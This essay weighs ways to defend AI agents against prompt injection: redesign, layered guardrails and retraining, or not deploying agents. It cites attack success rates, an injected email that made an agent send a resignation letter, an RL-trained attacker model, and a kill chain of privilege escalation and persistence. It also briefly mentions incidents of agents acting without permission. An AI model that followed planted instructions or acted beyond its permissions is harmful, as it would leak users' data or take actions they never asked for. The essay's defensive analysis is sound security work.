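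In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that "general safeguards are impossible with today's LLMs". They think an agent can have only two of three qualities: fast, smart and secure. They say a drive-through restaurant should choose fast and secure, with an agent that understands food orders and passes anything else to a manager. They call prompt injection "unsolvable" but also admit that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible, so their argument is strongest as a claim about current models.

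The best objection to a redesign is that newer models may already resist the attacks it would stop, while it would keep the agent from doing some useful tasks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July 2026 that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent had worked in 129 scenarios. Willison (2026) that month quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) repeated that prevention is impossible in general but added that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

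But zero successes in 129 scenarios is limited evidence, because if attacks worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of that size would still find none about 5% of the time. On the stronger test from professional testers, attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time before any other safeguards were applied.

Willison drew a similar lesson from a larger trial, in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to trick it into revealing a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Willison was surprised and credited the labs' training. He still advised against using such a system "where a prompt injection attack could cause irreversible damage", because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

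Narisetty and colleagues warn that redesigned agents have undergone few adaptive tests. Unlike with a classifier, though, a team can check some of a redesigned agent's rules without such tests by reading the code that enforces them, such as the code that allows mail only to Bob.

### Keep layering and retraining

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate but which companies can make harder and more expensive to run. It trained a model to attack its browser agent, rewarding the model for successful attacks. Before committing to an attack, the model can test a draft in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the text. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, which should help OpenAI find some attacks before they do.

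One attack the search found was an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks from this search, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to all users. OpenAI says it works this way because the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". This is certainly true of a browser agent that may have to open any page and press any button, since nobody can list its permitted actions in advance.

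Layers can also act at different stages of an attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into seven steps, starting with prompt injection. Later steps include gaining more privileges, staying in the system and spreading to others. Defenders can interrupt the attack at any step. A layer that stops the agent from gaining new privileges is less likely to miss the same attacks as one that scans incoming text.

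*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) measured what each layer of defense adds, using 847 planted texts on seven models. A filter on the retrieved documents cut the attack success rate from 73.2% to 41.0%. Adding clearer separation of instructions and documents in the prompt lowered it to 23.4%, and adding a check on the model's answers lowered it to 8.7%. The attacks were fixed in advance, and the models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are old. The filter stopped 78% of the crudest attacks but only 42% of the most sophisticated ones. Those sophisticated attacks made up most of the ones that survived all three layers.

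The main objection is that a company mostly measures its progress against attacks it already has. Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily help. Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more prompt injections had left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times over. A company could then train on thousands of examples and learn little about the next attack.

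Defenders of layering can reply that they constantly search for new attacks, using attacking models that improve as fast as the agents do. When attacks in Anthropic's old test stopped succeeding, the company replaced it with a harder one, which is better than continuing to report zero successful attacks. But this defense depends on the company finding new attacks before outsiders use them, and only the company can see how often it does.

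The companies that keep adding guardrails have adopted some ideas from people who favour redesign. OpenAI now wants to limit the damage even when an attacker manipulates the agent. One of its checks looks for cases where the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it. The check doesn't have to recognise the text the attacker planted.

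Anthropic has responded to lower attack success rates by giving its browser agent more freedom. In August 2025, it advised against letting the agent act without supervision. Now a classifier approves the agent's actions by default, though users can switch this off. That may be reasonable with much better models, but a lower success rate per attack doesn't necessarily reduce the total harm, because the agent can do more before a person checks its actions.

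### Leave the agent out

Government agencies are more cautious. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer. In a summary that New Business reprinted, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that if you can't "understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions, it is not ready for deployment". David C had made the same point about language models in general, and advised designers to imagine the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

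One objection is that this rules out much of what people want agents to do. Reading mail, for example, is usually a sensitive task. Leaving the work to people isn't safe either, because scammers fool people too. OpenAI points out that companies already expect customers to mislead their support staff, so they cap the refunds an employee can give instead of closing the support desk.

The agencies could answer that an email that fools one copy of a model may fool thousands of others, while the people in an office differ and may not all fall for the same email. Their advice is also meant for the present. Information Security Buzz reports that the UK centre wants companies to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and security tools improve.

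The centre has already gone further than a simple "low-risk only" rule. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes interim advice issued in August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models acted without permission. For higher-risk agents, the centre recommends a strong sandbox, network connections off by default and a way to halt the agent immediately. It also warns organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model. This advice is close to the redesigners' position, with the option of not deploying the agent if these controls are impractical.

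### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a company's assistant reads 10,000 messages from outsiders each month. One in 1,000 is hostile, and the guardrail misses 2% of those. We assume that every miss leads to a successful attack. All the numbers are invented, but the calculation is the one a real team would make:

10,000 × 1/1,000 × 0.02 = 0.2 successful attacks per month

That is one successful attack every five months. Suppose an attacker picks this company and sends 500 tailored messages in a month. At the same miss rate, 500 × 0.02 = 10 of them succeed. The guardrail works as well as before, but the company has fifty times as many successful attacks because someone targeted it.

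Assuming the miss rate stays at 2% is also optimistic. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 28% of the time against PIGuard, and at that rate 140 of the 500 messages would work.

Suppose further that a redesign would stop all these attacks but cost $2,000 a month in upkeep and lost tasks. Whether it is worth the money depends on what the agent is allowed to do:

| What a successful attack achieves | Harm per success | Quiet month (0.2 successes) | Targeted month (10 successes) |
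|---|---|---|---|
| Files a message in the wrong folder | $5 | $1 | $50 |
| Pays a false refund | $300 | $60 | $3,000 |
| Emails the payroll file to a stranger | $100,000 | $20,000 | At least $100,000 |

The guardrail is enough for filing messages, even during the attack. Redesigning how the agent handles the payroll file is worth its cost even in a quiet month. Refunds are harder to decide because the right choice depends on how often someone targets the company, which it can't know in advance.

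A team may be able to keep a guardrail if it can undo the agent's actions. If the company holds each refund for a day and staff catch nine out of ten false ones, the average harm falls to $30 per success. Ten successes then cost $300, and the company can keep the guardrail. But the delay helps only if someone notices the false refunds. The company can't take back the payroll file once a stranger has it, so any check has to happen before the agent sends it.

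For harm like that, the monthly average is also misleading. The company receives about 120 hostile messages in a quiet year, and the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.98^120 ≈ 91%

To bring this below 1%, the guardrail could miss no more than about one hostile message in 12,000. One campaign of 500 messages during the year would lower that limit to about one in 62,000. I would not trust any current guardrail to meet such a target, because no published test comes close to showing that one could.

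The company can decide separately for each of the assistant's tasks. It could use an ordinary guardrail for sorting mail and writing drafts, cap and delay the refunds, and give the assistant no access to the payroll file.

### Numbers worth asking for

In this example, the 2% success rate is the number a real team would find hardest to obtain. It should come from an adaptive test on the same kind of task, since the results for coding and screen control were so different. The rate also depends heavily on the model. In the benchmark figures that Schneier quoted, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, about one of the 500 tailored messages would succeed against the first model and 15 or 16 against the second. Both companies have released newer models since then.

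A team also needs to know how the success rate changes with the number of attempts. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, less than the 3.0% expected if the attempts were independent. A company that expects a campaign of 500 messages would have to guess the success rate beyond that point.

False alarms are easy to underestimate when attacks are rare. Ramakrishnan and Balaji's three layers wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless documents. At that rate, the company's guardrail would flag about 570 harmless messages a month along with the ten or so hostile ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged messages would be attacks, and the staff who review them might soon stop reading carefully.

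Teams also need to use realistic tasks to test how often guardrails stop an agent from doing its work. Ramakrishnan and Balaji reported that their models kept 94.3% of their performance, but they measured this mostly with sets of general questions. An agent can answer such questions well and still fail to process an invoice because a filter removed the line with the amount.

Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude in Chrome with and without safeguards, but no figures for false alarms or lost tasks, which a team can measure on its own messages. Few teams can build a strong adaptive attack, so most depend on vendors and outside testers to publish results from such attacks, preferably over several hundred attempts.
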